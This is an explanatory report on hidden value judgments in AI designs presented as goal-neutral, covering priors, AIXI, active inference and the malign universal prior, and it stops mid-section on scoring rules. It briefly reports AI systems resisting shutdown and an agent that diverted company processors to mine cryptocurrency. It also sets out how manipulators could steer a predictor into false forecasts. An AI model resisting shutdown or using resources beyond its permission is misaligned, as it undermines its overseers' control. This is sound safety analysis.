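# Hidden Value Judgments in AI Designs Presented as Goal-Neutral

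## What it means to say a design has no goals

A goal-neutral AI design is one whose makers or advocates say it favours no state of the world over another. Such designs respond to an old worry in AI safety research, which is that a system that pursues goals very capably needs good ones, and people disagree about which goals are good. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) work at LawZero, a non-profit laboratory founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In *The Scientist AI*, they call human values "notoriously difficult to specify, subject to revision, and far from universally shared". One response to this problem is to build in no values, by making a machine that only finds out how the world works and leaving people to decide what they want.

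An agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions, and its policy is the rule that links the two. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better. Decision theory describes a rational agent as one whose policy yields the highest utility on average, given its beliefs. Those beliefs start as a prior, the probabilities the agent holds before it sees any data, and become a posterior once it has seen some. A training objective is the score that a training process raises or lowers by adjusting a system's internal numbers. The finished system need not have anything like that objective as a goal. For example, natural selection favoured human ancestors who left more surviving offspring, but few people spend their lives trying to have as many children as possible.

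In this report, a preference is a ranking of outcomes that the system itself acts on. A value judgment is a design choice that evidence alone cannot settle and that changes which outcomes the system makes more likely.

Three families of AI design are presented as neutral. One is predictors, which output only a probability or a likely continuation. For example, a predictor asked whether a drug will treat a lung disease returns a probability. A prominent predictor is LawZero's Scientist AI, which is meant to be indifferent to the effects of its forecasts. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares the system's central component to an ideal scientific theory. A theory of gravity, for instance, predicts that an apple will fall regardless of who is under the tree.

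Curiosity-driven agents act, but nobody gives them an outside task such as winning a game or selling a product. Their objective refers to their own knowledge or their own range of options. One version rewards information gain, which is how much the agent expects an observation to change its probabilities over hypotheses. Another rewards empowerment, which is how far the agent's actions can determine its future states. Elon Musk's proposal of a maximally curious AI is a design of this kind.

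During pretraining, a self-supervised language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, without human labels. The pretrained model is a predictor in form, but an unusual one, because it predicts what people write, and people write with purposes. The argument for its neutrality is that it will continue a pacifist's letter as readily as a general's memoirs.

### Goal agnosticism

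*FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?*, a 2023 LessWrong essay, gives one careful definition, under which a goal-agnostic system must meet two conditions. First, a random sample of the system's behaviour must have a negligible chance of being a dangerously capable optimiser with incorrigible preferences about the outside world, where "negligible" means roughly the chance of guessing a block of text from its cryptographic hash. Second, the system must have no unconditional preferences over external world states. If one describes it as a rational agent at all, the best description must be of an agent that cares only about how it maps inputs to outputs.

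An unconditional preference can still be outweighed by other preferences. In the author's example, someone values cheese at 100, garlic at 1,000 and bread at minus 1. Offered cheese or garlic bread, they choose the garlic bread, which is worth 999 to them, but they still dislike bread as much as before. A conditional preference, by contrast, is absent until some input triggers it. For example, a language model given half a chess game continues like a player who wants to win, but that preference is absent when the model is given half a recipe.

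The essay illustrates this with two machines. InertBot does nothing, and DevilBot tries to output whatever leads to the worst possible outcomes. A switch joins them, so that one setting runs InertBot and the other runs DevilBot. The combined machine passes the preference condition, because turning it on does not by itself commit it to wanting anything. It fails the rarity condition badly, since one of its two settings is DevilBot. The essay compares a large language model to the same switch with 10^500 positions, only one of which is DevilBot.

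However, people choose their prompts for a purpose, sometimes a bad one, rather than sampling a language model at random. The rarity condition doesn't require DevilBot to be hard to find by deliberate search. The author concedes this and says people should treat the core capabilities of a strong goal-agnostic system as riskier than nuclear weapons.

The definition also excludes more than its name suggests. A predictor trained to reproduce one particular human in all conditions fails the definition, because humans have preferences about the world and a perfect copy of their behaviour would show those preferences. An agent built to learn as many digits of pi as possible also fails; in the comments under the essay, the author calls that "definitely a goal". Many curiosity-driven agents must likewise fail, because an agent that acts to know more has a use for telescopes, computers and electricity.

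Broad predictors are the author's best candidates, based on an argument about training. Suppose a predictor is trained on the games of a chess player and of a player of antichess, where the aim is to lose one's pieces. If the antichess player's aims influence its prediction of an ordinary chess game, the prediction is wrong and training weakens that influence. In an antichess game, the same aims improve the prediction, so training preserves them. Training therefore ties each aim to its own type of game. As the data expands to include other games, then computer programs, laboratory logs and video, the preferences common to all of it shrink towards nothing.

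This is reasoning about what training should do. The author admits that small experiments could count against it but could not prove it of future models. The argument looks weakest where people agree. The author grants that a predictor trained on all humans might keep whatever values all humans share, and is untroubled by that. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors*, a July 2026 post, gives a reason for more concern: humans generally do not want to die, and researchers have observed AI systems resisting shutdown.

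### Does everything have a utility function?

A sceptic can object that the question is empty. For any policy, we can define a utility function that equals 1 as long as the system does what the policy dictates, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 from the first departure onwards. A system that follows the policy maximises this function perfectly. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches, which maximises a function that rewards exactly those twitches. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah drew the conclusion, and *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out the argument: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function does not make behaviour goal-directed.

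Some utility function always describes a design, so a critic cannot infer dangerous goals from mathematical consistency alone, and an advocate cannot defend a design by claiming that no utility function describes it.

The *FAQ* replies that finding a description in terms of conditional preferences proves nothing, because one exists for every system. A system qualifies when no description in terms of unconditional preferences over the world fits it. Taken literally, this definition is too strict for any system to meet, because a system's outputs are events in the world, and a utility function over world histories can be rigged to fit them. A footnote fixes this by tying the "best" description to simplicity. "It wants checkmate" describes a chess engine far more briefly than a table of its moves does, but "It wants to twitch exactly like this" is no shorter than a record of the twitches.

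Simplicity has to be measured somehow, though. In 2018 Laurent Orseau and colleagues devised a test that computes the probability that an observed system is an "agent" rather than a "device". According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), the test starts from a universal prior over utility functions, which gives some weight to every computable one and more to those with shorter programs. So whether a machine is judged to have goals can depend on a prior. The evidence for the method is also thin. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau's group tried it only in small gridworlds, which are toy environments made of squares.

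MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better an observer predicts a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a named goal than by assuming that it picks at random. Suppose a mouse stands between two places, sees which one has cheese, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. A model that assumes the mouse picks at random gets an average log score of −0.69 per choice. The best model that assumes the mouse seeks cheese but sometimes errs gets −0.50. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. In this example, the scale runs from 0 for a random mouse to 0.69 for one that always goes towards the cheese. A mouse that always flees the cheese also gets 0.69, because always fleeing is as unlikely to happen by chance as always approaching. The measure is provably zero for any outcome the system cannot affect.

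Saying that a design has "no goals" has a definite meaning if someone first specifies which goal is being tested for. If every possible utility function is allowed, one can be constructed to give a perfect score to any system whose behaviour contains no randomness.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, illustrate the difficulty of naming goals with a mouse that approaches a piece of cheese. The mouse might want this cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and it is unclear whether it would still come if it could only eat the cheese tomorrow. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up in it whichever way it turns, so aimless wandering counts as optimal black-hole-seeking. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that any figure reflects how well a formal model fits the system.

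That claim is probably stronger than their examples require. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but it is definite once someone has fixed the frame. The examples do rule out an unqualified certificate that a system has no goals. A tester can report that a system shows no tendency towards the outcomes on a list, but someone has to decide which outcomes to list.

### Breaking a symmetry

Fornasiere and colleagues describe agency as resting on affordances (the actions open to a system), intelligence and goal-directedness, each of which comes in degrees. On their account, an agent is goal-directed if it "breaks an a priori symmetry" by favouring one of two otherwise equal outcomes. A chess engine is goal-directed because it favours winning over losing.

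Their test case is a classifier, a program that assigns cases to classes, here by giving each class a probability. Training on log likelihood scores the classifier by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. They hold that a classifier trained this way has no preference, but that it would have one if the score gave one class double weight.

A small calculation shows what the extra weight does. Suppose that among scans that look alike, one in three contains a tumour. Under plain log likelihood the best report is 1/3. If tumours count double, training maximises

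2 · (1/3) · log *q* + (2/3) · log(1 − *q*),

and the best report *q* is 1/2. In general a true frequency *p* becomes 2*p*/(1 + *p*).

The second classifier probably has no preferences, since it does nothing to cause or prevent tumours. Its developer considers a missed tumour worse than a false alarm and gave it twice the weight. By the definitions used here, that weighting is a value judgment, but the example confuses it with a preference.

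The unweighted classifier is not necessarily neutral either. Suppose the score stays the same but every tumour scan appears twice in the training set. Training then maximises exactly the same sum as before, and the best report is again 1/2. Yet the score is still plain log likelihood, which is supposed to be neutral. Whether the trained classifier counts as neutral or partial depends on whether one takes the dataset as given. Fornasiere and colleagues make this qualification when they discuss language models, saying that a model of human text is not goal-directed "relative to its training corpus".

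The phrase "a priori" hides a similar dependence, because two outcomes are symmetrical only by some standard of evenness. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), LawZero's formal treatment, makes the standard explicit. It considers shuffles of the future that leave the past and the prior unchanged, and calls a predictor neutral if its answers stay the same under every such shuffle. This definition gives neutrality "only up to the evenness of the prior", so if the prior is uneven, a predictor can have the same bias and still count as neutral.

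### Where to draw the box

Both definitions apply to "a system", so whether a design meets them can depend on what one counts as the system. Replies to comments on the *FAQ* about thermostats, dogs and natural selection make this point repeatedly. A thermostat is goal agnostic in an uninteresting way, but a thermostat set to 72 degrees is not goal agnostic. For a trained language model, three different answers can be true at once. The training process has something like a preference about an external object, the model, which it alters until the score improves. The model itself may have no unconditional preferences, while a character it plays when prompted, such as a chess champion or a swindler, may have many.

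The system can also be defined more broadly, to include the product people use. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that a language model easily becomes goal-directed through the software around it, instruction tuning, or reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its outputs. LawZero distinguishes explicit from implicit agency. Agency is explicit when engineers put a model in a loop that prompts it to keep acting until a task is done, since anyone can read the loop. It is implicit when goal-directed behaviour appears that no designer specified. According to LawZero, this happens because pretraining teaches a model to imitate people with goals, and reinforcement learning then strengthens that tendency.

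In the most striking case LawZero cites, researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba reported in December 2025 that one of their agents had opened a connection to an outside address and diverted company processors to mining cryptocurrency. The agent was acting towards an end that nobody had assigned, but the case does not show which stage of training was responsible, and LawZero grants that studies of such behaviour often leave the cause open. When a developer says "the model has no goals", that may still be true of the pretrained network but not of the product.

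In its broadest sense, the claim that a design has no goals covers the developer as well as the system. Philosophers were debating this version before language models existed, as the neutrality thesis, which holds that technology carries no values of its own. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) discusses the best-known example, the bridges that the New York planner Robert Moses is said to have built to keep Black people out. Historians dispute the story, but it works as a thought experiment. Joseph Pitt, who defends the thesis, holds that such a bridge would tell us only about its architect's values. The bridge does not endorse any state of the world or make decisions.

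As Swoboda and Lauwaert point out, most writers in the debate call a technology value-laden when its design by itself gives good reason to expect effects that fit a certain value. A bridge too low for buses is value-laden in this sense, even though Pitt is right that it has no preferences.

### No preferences, or no value judgments

The slogan "no goals" therefore covers both the claim that the system has no preferences and the claim that its design rests on no value judgments. Evidence for the first is not evidence for the second, as a hypothetical example shows.

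A hospital has one place left on a home-nursing scheme and two patients who could use it. It consults a predictor that developers trained on past records to maximize plain log likelihood. The predictor is perfectly calibrated, so events it gives a 40% chance happen 40% of the time. It puts patient A's chance of an emergency admission within a year at 40% and patient B's at 25%. It puts A's chance of death within a year at 5% and B's at 15%. The screen has room for one number, and the hospital gives the place to whoever scores higher. The place therefore goes to A if the developers display the chance of admission, and to B if they display the chance of death.

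The predictor has no preference between the two patients, since its training did not reward it for who received care and it takes no action to secure either result. But the claim that its design contains no value judgments is false, because the hospital's records cannot show whether an admission or a death should count, and the choice between them determines who gets the nurse.

Bengio and colleagues face a choice of this kind when they specify which harmful event their safety check should guard against. They call it a normative decision for humans to make and do not claim to have resolved it.

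An advocate of neutral design can fairly reply that the judgment in the hospital example lies in the question put to the predictor, not in the predictor itself. If the system can answer any question, the hospital makes that judgment openly when it chooses what to ask. But the choice of prior remains inside the predictor. Two predictors can take in the same records, answer the same question and give different probabilities because they started from different priors, and a hospital that sees only one of them has no way of knowing that a choice was made.

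## How a prior can do the work of a preference

A prior is a set of beliefs, and an agent's beliefs affect what it does only in combination with its utilities. Expected utility multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, so changing a probability can have exactly the same effect as changing a utility. The prior still looks less like a value than any other part of a design, because enough evidence should correct a wrong belief, whereas no evidence can show that a preference, such as a dislike of bread, is wrong.

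### Exchanging probabilities for utilities

Suppose a town is deciding whether to build a levee, and puts the chance of a flood at 0.2. The utility of each outcome is minus the amount of money the town loses compared with the best choice for that weather. Building a levee in a dry year loses 3 units, and having no levee in a flood loses 10. The other two outcomes have a utility of 0. Building then has an expected utility of 0.8 × −3 = −2.4, and not building has 0.2 × −10 = −2.0, so the town doesn't build.

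A second town puts the chance of a flood at 0.4. Compared with the first town, it gives flood losses half as much weight and dry-weather losses 4/3 as much.

| | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a flood | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Utility of a flood with no levee | −10 | −5 |
| Utility of a dry year with a levee | −3 | −4 |
| Expected utility of building | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| Expected utility of not building | −2.0 | −2.0 |

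Every expected value is unchanged, so the towns make the same choice. If the same scaling applies to everything else they care about, they will also agree on every other decision that depends on the flood. Multiplying the utilities in each state of the world by the old probability divided by the new one works for any two sets of probabilities, as long as neither rules out something the other allows. Here the multipliers are 0.2/0.4 = 1/2 and 0.8/0.6 = 4/3.

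Economists and statisticians call utilities that vary in this way state-dependent. *State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1990) examines the standard proofs that a person's choices reveal a unique set of probabilities. It shows that the probabilities are unique only once someone has decided which prizes are worth the same in every state. In the paper's example, the prizes are sums of money in two currencies, and the states are different exchange rates. The same choices reveal one set of probabilities if one assumes that the first currency has a constant value, and a different set if one assumes that the second does. This is one reason it is hard to infer preferences from behaviour.

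A designer can also use the exchange in the other direction. Suppose the first town buys planning software whose developer leaves the utilities alone but sets the flood probability to 0.4. Building now has an expected utility of −1.8 and not building −4.0, so the software recommends a levee. A rival developer keeps the probability at 0.2 but counts flood losses as 20 instead of 10 and dry-weather losses as 2.25 instead of 3. This gives the same expected utilities and the same recommendation, although the first developer's change looks like a technical setting and the rival's looks like a policy.

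After enough years, flood records will move the first developer's probability close to the true rate, but they won't change the second developer's weights. A prior therefore has the same effect as a preference only until data override it, which happens quickly in some designs and never in others.

### The universal prior and its reference machine

A prior that suited every problem would remove the need to choose between priors. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a candidate, now called the universal prior. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, reports that its advocates think it may solve the old philosophical problem of how to justify predicting the future from past data.

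The universal prior probability of some data is the chance that a universal computer, which can run any program, produces output beginning with those data when its program is chosen by coin flips. A particular 10-bit program has probability 1/1,024, and each further bit halves the chance. To predict the next bit, one keeps only the programs whose output matches the data so far, then compares the total probability of those that continue with a 1 and those that continue with a 0. After a long run of 010101, for example, the matching programs include one that alternates forever and one that alternates a million times and then prints only zeros. The second program has to contain the number and an extra instruction. If these take 20 bits, it is about a million times less probable than the first.

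However, the length of a program depends on the computer, or equivalently on the programming language. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, invents a language called python^10, which is Python except that the programmer must type every letter outside quotation marks ten times. Any Python program can be written in python^10 with only about forty extra characters, because Python's exec command runs quoted text as code. The programmer types each of the four letters in "exec" ten times, then puts the ordinary Python program inside quotation marks.

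The invariance theorem generalises this trick. Any universal computer can simulate any other using a translator program of fixed length, so changing the reference machine changes the length of the shortest program for any data by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, explain why this is useful for prediction. If a deterministic program generates the data, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest such program, and changing the reference machine changes that limit by at most a constant.

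Sterkenburg gives a similar guarantee for probabilistic forecasts. Suppose a forecaster's loss on each prediction is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to what then happened. If its prior gives a hypothesis the weight *w*, its total loss exceeds that hypothesis's by at most −log₂ *w*, however long the data go on. This bound is 10 bits for a weight of 1/1,024 and about 20 bits for a weight of one in a million, a difference that hardly matters over a billion predictions.

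It can matter a great deal over a few thousand, though, because the constant has no upper limit. Sterkenburg points out that once the data are fixed, someone can pick two reference machines whose probabilities for those data differ by any ratio. Leike and Hutter add that a machine whose shortest program is longer than *m* bits offers no guarantee of fewer than *m* errors. A hospital with two thousand patient records could still have too few for the data to outweigh the prior.

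No computer can run the universal prior either. Sterkenburg retells the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument for this. Given any computable predictor, one can write a program that, at each step, prints a bit to which the predictor assigns a probability of no more than 50%. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. A working system must therefore approximate the universal prior, and the approximation brings in assumptions of its own. Defenders usually answer that different universal priors converge as data accumulate, and that computable approximations exist. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) argues that they cannot rely on both answers, because the approximations do not always converge.

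The remaining argument for neutrality is that these priors favour simplicity, in the form of short programs, which looks like good scientific practice. Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity contributes much. One can write the same family of priors as mixtures with any computable set of weights, without mentioning program length. The priors are provably reliable because they rule out no computable hypothesis, and the extra weight for short programs adds nothing to that proof.

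For a pure predictor, then, the choice of reference machine matters, but it can add only a limited amount of prediction error in total. The choice is a value judgment in the sense used here when people act on the early forecasts, and it gradually becomes less of one afterwards.

### Agents that never collect the correcting evidence

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, is a mathematical model of an agent that starts from the universal prior and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it, but theorists use it as an ideal. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), if the environment is computable and someone specifies a time horizon or a scheme for discounting later rewards, AIXI does best on average over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior: "no other agent achieves higher expected reward under this prior".

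The last three words of that guarantee matter most. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it forecast, so it can discover its mistakes, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own actions, but generally not of those it never takes. If its prior leads it to avoid an action, it doesn't collect the data that would correct the prior. Leike and Hutter found no invariance theorem for AIXI, and constructed two universal priors that show why there cannot be one.

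Leike and Hutter call one of these priors the indifference prior. It applies to an agent that chooses between two actions at each step and counts only the rewards of the first *m* steps. They modify an ordinary reference machine so that every program starts with *m* extra bits, one for each step. Where the bit is 1, the new machine swaps the agent's two actions before passing them to the old program. All patterns of extra bits have equal weight. Suppose the old prior gave the left button a 10% chance of paying out and the right button a 90% chance. Under the new prior, the buttons are swapped in half of the programs by weight, so each has a 50% chance. Pressing one to find out doesn't help, because each step's swap is independent of the others. All policies therefore have the same expected reward, and AIXI's choices depend entirely on how it breaks ties.

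The indifference prior is contrived. Its machine has no programs of *m* bits or fewer, and lengthening the agent's life requires building a new machine.

The dogmatic prior is more worrying. Take any computable policy, such as always pressing the left button. Leike and Hutter define an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it, a condition they call hell. The dogmatic prior gives weight 1/2 to this environment and *ε*/2 to the ordinary mixture, for a small number *ε*. It still gives some weight to every computable environment, so it counts as a universal prior.

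Let *ε* be 0.1, so that the hell environment has a prior weight of 0.5 and the ordinary one 0.05. (These priors need not add up to 1.) While the agent obeys, both environments produce the same observations, so the odds stay at 10 to 1 in favor of the hell environment, which keeps a posterior weight of 1/1.1, or about 0.909. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1. If the agent disobeyed, it would get 0 in the hell environment and at most 1 in the ordinary one, so disobeying is worth at most 0.1/1.1, or about 0.091. Obeying is worth the same in both environments. The agent therefore obeys whenever it expects more than 0.1 from doing so.

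If the left button actually gives a reward of 0.3 every time and the right button gives 1, the agent could discover with a single press of the right button that switching would more than triple its reward, but it never presses it. In Leike and Hutter's own example, the agent is rewarded for each bit it predicts correctly. The prior makes it keep following a policy that gets only every third bit right, although random guessing would get half of them right on average.

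The first agent presses the left button only because its prior leads it to expect more reward from doing so. Its reward function doesn't mention buttons, and the agent would press the right one if it believed that would bring more reward. To an observer, it would seem to like the left button, and unlike the planning software's flood estimate, the prior has this effect permanently.

The change of prior is tiny when measured in bits. The dogmatic prior still gives the ordinary mixture a weight of 0.05, so a pure predictor that switched to the new prior would lose at most 4.3 bits in total, but the agent with the two buttons loses 70% of its reward forever.

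Leike and Hutter prove that, for an agent with a finite lifetime, any policy is the only optimal one under some universal prior, for as long as the agent sticks to it. This resembles the sceptic's argument that any behaviour maximises some utility function, except that here the utility function stays fixed and the prior is chosen to fit the behaviour. Calling an agent optimal under a universal prior therefore rules out no behaviour until one knows which prior. Scores on a well-known measure of machine intelligence by Shane Legg and Hutter, which averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments, also depend on this choice. Under a suitable universal prior, a machine that does nothing gets almost the highest possible score.

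### Natural machines and extra exploration

An obvious remedy is to require a natural reference machine, but "natural" is hard to define. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller to weight machines by how easily other machines can imitate them, but no stable weights exist. Another proposal is to require a short translator program between the chosen machine and some standard one, but the standard machine must then be chosen. This requirement would also not reliably exclude dogmatic priors, because the translators in Leike and Hutter's construction are short whenever the enforced policy is simple, and "do nothing" is a very simple policy.

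One could also average over all the machines instead of choosing one. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that such an average belongs to the same class of priors as before, so the choice of machine becomes a choice of weights for the average. The paper concludes that if some machines are better suited to induction, they cannot be a class that allows arbitrary weights. This narrows the search for natural machines slightly but does not identify any.

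The other remedy leaves the prior alone and makes the agent explore. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, which is related to the knowledge-seeking agents that act only to learn, adds bursts of exploration to Bayesian planning. It approaches the best achievable reward on average over time, whatever the reference machine. But Leike and Hutter point out that it must take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet its guarantee by entering a trap, a situation it cannot leave, because even a miserable result may then be the best available. An ordinary Bayesian agent that looks far enough ahead eventually does as well as possible without extra exploration in certain environments where every mistake is reversible. The real world contains irreversible mistakes, so somebody has to decide how much risk the agent may take to correct its prior, which is also a value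 judgment.

Nobody would choose a dogmatic prior, but an ordinary preference for simplicity can also change how an agent acts. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) adapt AIXI so that the agent predicts its own actions together with the rest of the world. They prove that a simplicity prior then links the agent's policy to its surroundings, because a universe that contains similar agents has a shorter description. A program for such a universe can describe one agent and reuse that description for the others. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do.

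Suppose two such agents each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Let *q* be the probability that the other agent makes the same choice. The expected reward is 3*q* for cooperating and *q* + 5(1 − *q*) for defecting, so cooperating is better when *q* exceeds 5/7. A designer can therefore determine whether the agent cooperates by choosing a prior that puts *q* above or below 5/7, without changing the rewards. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the link between similar agents is positive, but its strength depends on the prior.

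### Writing preferences as expectations

In active inference, designers openly use a prior in place of a preference. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed active inference as a theory of brain and behaviour, and some engineers use it to build artificial agents. Such an agent has a model of the observations it expects and acts to bring them about, with no separate reward function. A designer who wants a robot to keep warm gives it a prior expectation of being warm.

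Friston and colleagues, in *Active inference and epistemic value* (2015), give each possible plan a score called expected free energy, where lower is better. In one common form it is

expected free energy = −(expected log prior probability of the observations) − (expected information gain).

Suppose the robot's prior gives 0.9 to warmth and 0.1 to cold. It has two plans, one certain to take it indoors to warmth and one certain to leave it in the cold, and it would learn nothing new from either. The plans score −ln 0.9 = 0.11 and −ln 0.1 = 2.30, so the robot picks the lower score and goes indoors. An agent without this prior, but with a utility of 2.2 for warmth and 0 for cold, would have the same gap between the two plans. If the designer changes the prior to 0.99 and 0.01, the gap grows to 4.6, so in this framework a stronger expectation of warmth acts as a stronger preference for it.

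Critics asked why a creature that avoids surprise doesn't find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing surprising happens in one. Friston, Christopher Thornton and the philosopher Andy Clark answered the objection in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012). Their main reply is that surprise depends on what a creature expects. Humans expect to eat, move about and meet other people, so a week in a dark room would be very surprising, and only a creature adapted to dark rooms would find it unsurprising. The information-gain term also favors leaving, because the creature can learn nothing more by staying.

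The main reply succeeds, but only by putting everything the creature wants into its prior. That prior doesn't behave like a belief. If the robot revised its expectation of warmth in the usual way, a week of freezing nights would teach it to expect cold, and it would stop looking for a radiator. Designers therefore usually keep the preferred observations fixed and separate from the robot's forecasts of what each plan will bring. By the definitions used here, this prior is a preference, because the system ranks outcomes by it and acts on the ranking. Active inference at least makes that preference easy to find, because an inspector can read the numbers that specify it.

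### Agents inside the hypotheses

The preferences discussed so far came from a designer, either deliberately or through carelessness. In a 2016 blog post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior might introduce preferences that no designer chose, even in a system that only makes predictions. This is known as the malign-prior argument, and Xu's essay explains it step by step.

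The universal prior penalises long programs but not slow ones. A program that runs a universe from simple laws may therefore count as simpler than one that describes a single town. Some simple universes probably produce intelligent life. Xu roughly estimates the length of a program for such a universe using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. The rules, a starting pattern and an instruction for which cell to read might take 16 bytes, and Xu considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes plausible. By comparison, Xu guesses that the data behind an important decision made with the universal prior would contain at least a million bytes of information.

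Suppose the inhabitants of such a universe work out that their physics is simple. They could infer that a program which runs their universe and reads off some part of it has weight in the universal prior, and that someone elsewhere may be using this prior to make decisions. Xu describes a program that simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, outputs a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon. We could control its output by moving iron. The inhabitants could likewise arrange the parts of their universe that a short program would read, so that its output matches the data someone else is trying to predict. The program would gain weight with each correct prediction. At a decisive moment, they could make it predict something false to bring about a decision they want.

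An honest program would simulate our universe and read the output of the right camera, but picking out that camera from everything else in the universe takes many bits. The manipulators can concentrate on the few data streams that feed important decisions and come from people whose reference machine favours the manipulators. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses such a machine, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Together these guesses would give the manipulators an advantage of 30 to 40 bits. Their program doesn't need to be the shortest. If it is three bits longer than the honest one, it has an eighth of the honest program's weight, or a ninth of the two programs' combined weight, for as long as both fit the data.

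Xu argues that a program that predicts honestly and then cheats need not be longer than one that only predicts honestly, because the cheating isn't written into it. The program contains only laws, a starting pattern and a reading instruction, and the inhabitants come up with the plan themselves. Manipulators with opposite aims might not cancel each other out, because weight falls exponentially with program length, so a single simple universe could dominate any particular version of the prior.

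*Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* raises a harder problem: the inhabitants cannot observe which part of their universe the program reads, or how it turns what it reads into output. The essay describes a small machine with 80 possible output instructions and three options for each. That leaves 3^80 combinations, and the inhabitants have no evidence for choosing between them, however intelligent they are or however hard they try. In the comments, Christiano replies that a camera on Earth is also an extremely odd thing for a program to read. The inhabitants could send their message through many conspicuous channels at once, such as the highest-energy events in their universe, and would only need to do better than the camera. This comparison seems fair, but it rests on intuitions about the distribution of short programs that neither side can check.

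The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?*, objects that the inhabitants live inside a computable universe, so they cannot compute the universal prior or simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate people who use a practical approximation, but that would favour fast programs, and a program that runs whole universes is very slow. The inhabitants can therefore influence the universal prior but cannot work out how they would like to influence it, while the methods they can study give them hardly any weight. One commenter replies that an adviser can guess how a government will choose between ten experts without building a copy of the government. But nostalgebraist doubts that such an approximation is safe here. In fluid dynamics, leaving out a tiny amount of viscosity removes from the model the thin layer of air that largely determines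 the forces on a wing, and leaving out the limits of computation could be a similar mistake.

More recently, Wyeth (2025), a former sceptic, takes the argument more seriously in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. Wyeth used to think that if the universal prior gives weight to the possibility of living in a simulation, then so should we, and nobody has been manipulated. But the universal prior doesn't build in the fact that the predictor is a machine inside the universe it predicts. It treats data from inside a star as no stranger than data from a robot's sensors. A hypothesis in which somebody deliberately targets decision-makers therefore gains weight by explaining where the data come from, although we knew that already. Wyeth still sees obstacles, since the other universe has to be simple, evolve life fairly early, have a great deal of computing power and contain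 beings who care about influencing universes they can never visit. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* suggests one such repair, which is to build in the knowledge that the data are feeding a certain kind of predictor, so that manipulators gain no advantage from knowing it. The essay warns that competition between simulations would still be a problem.

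In the comments under Wyeth's essay, one reader proposes limiting both the length and the running time of the programs. The result is computable, and its total error still has a limit. Another reader replies that a limit on total error doesn't restrict when the errors occur. This is right, and it applies to every guarantee of this kind for prediction. Giving a probability of one in a thousand to something that then happens adds about 10 bits of error. A predictor limited to 1,000 bits of total error can therefore make a hundred such mistakes, and all of them could fall on the hundred days that matter most without violating the theorem.

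Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes the argument without the universal prior. In the example, humanity asks an honest, superintelligent oracle whether its president will look back with more approval on fighting a hostile alien civilisation or on giving in to it. The oracle reasons that many civilisations might simulate such moments, since they could do so with few resources, and that it is therefore probably in a simulation. If the simulators favour the aliens, they will show a satisfied president whenever the oracle recommends giving in. The oracle therefore honestly predicts more approval for giving in, and humanity loses territory by acting on that prediction.

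Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was to ask for a probability at all. Suppose the oracle is 99% sure that it is in a simulation, where giving in brings approval, and 1% sure that it is in the real world, where fighting brings approval. It then predicts that giving in is far more likely to bring approval. But if the decision matters 10,000 times as much in the real world, the simulation has a weight of 0.99 and the real world a weight of 100, so fighting is clearly better. As with the levee, the decision depends on probability multiplied by importance, and the oracle's answer contains only the probability. Matolcsi doubts that any of this will matter in practice soon. No experiment has tested it, because nobody can run the universal prior.

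## Scoring rules and predictions that change what they predict

Developers train large language models on the same logarithmic loss that appears in the error guarantees for the universal prior. This loss is one of infinitely many sound ways to grade a forecast, and data cannot determine which one a developer should use.

### What each rule forgives

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Suppose a forecaster gives an event the probability *f*. The two best-known rules are

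log score = ln *f* if the event happens, ln(1 − *f*) if it does not

Brier score = (1 − *f*)² if the event happens, *f*² if it does not.

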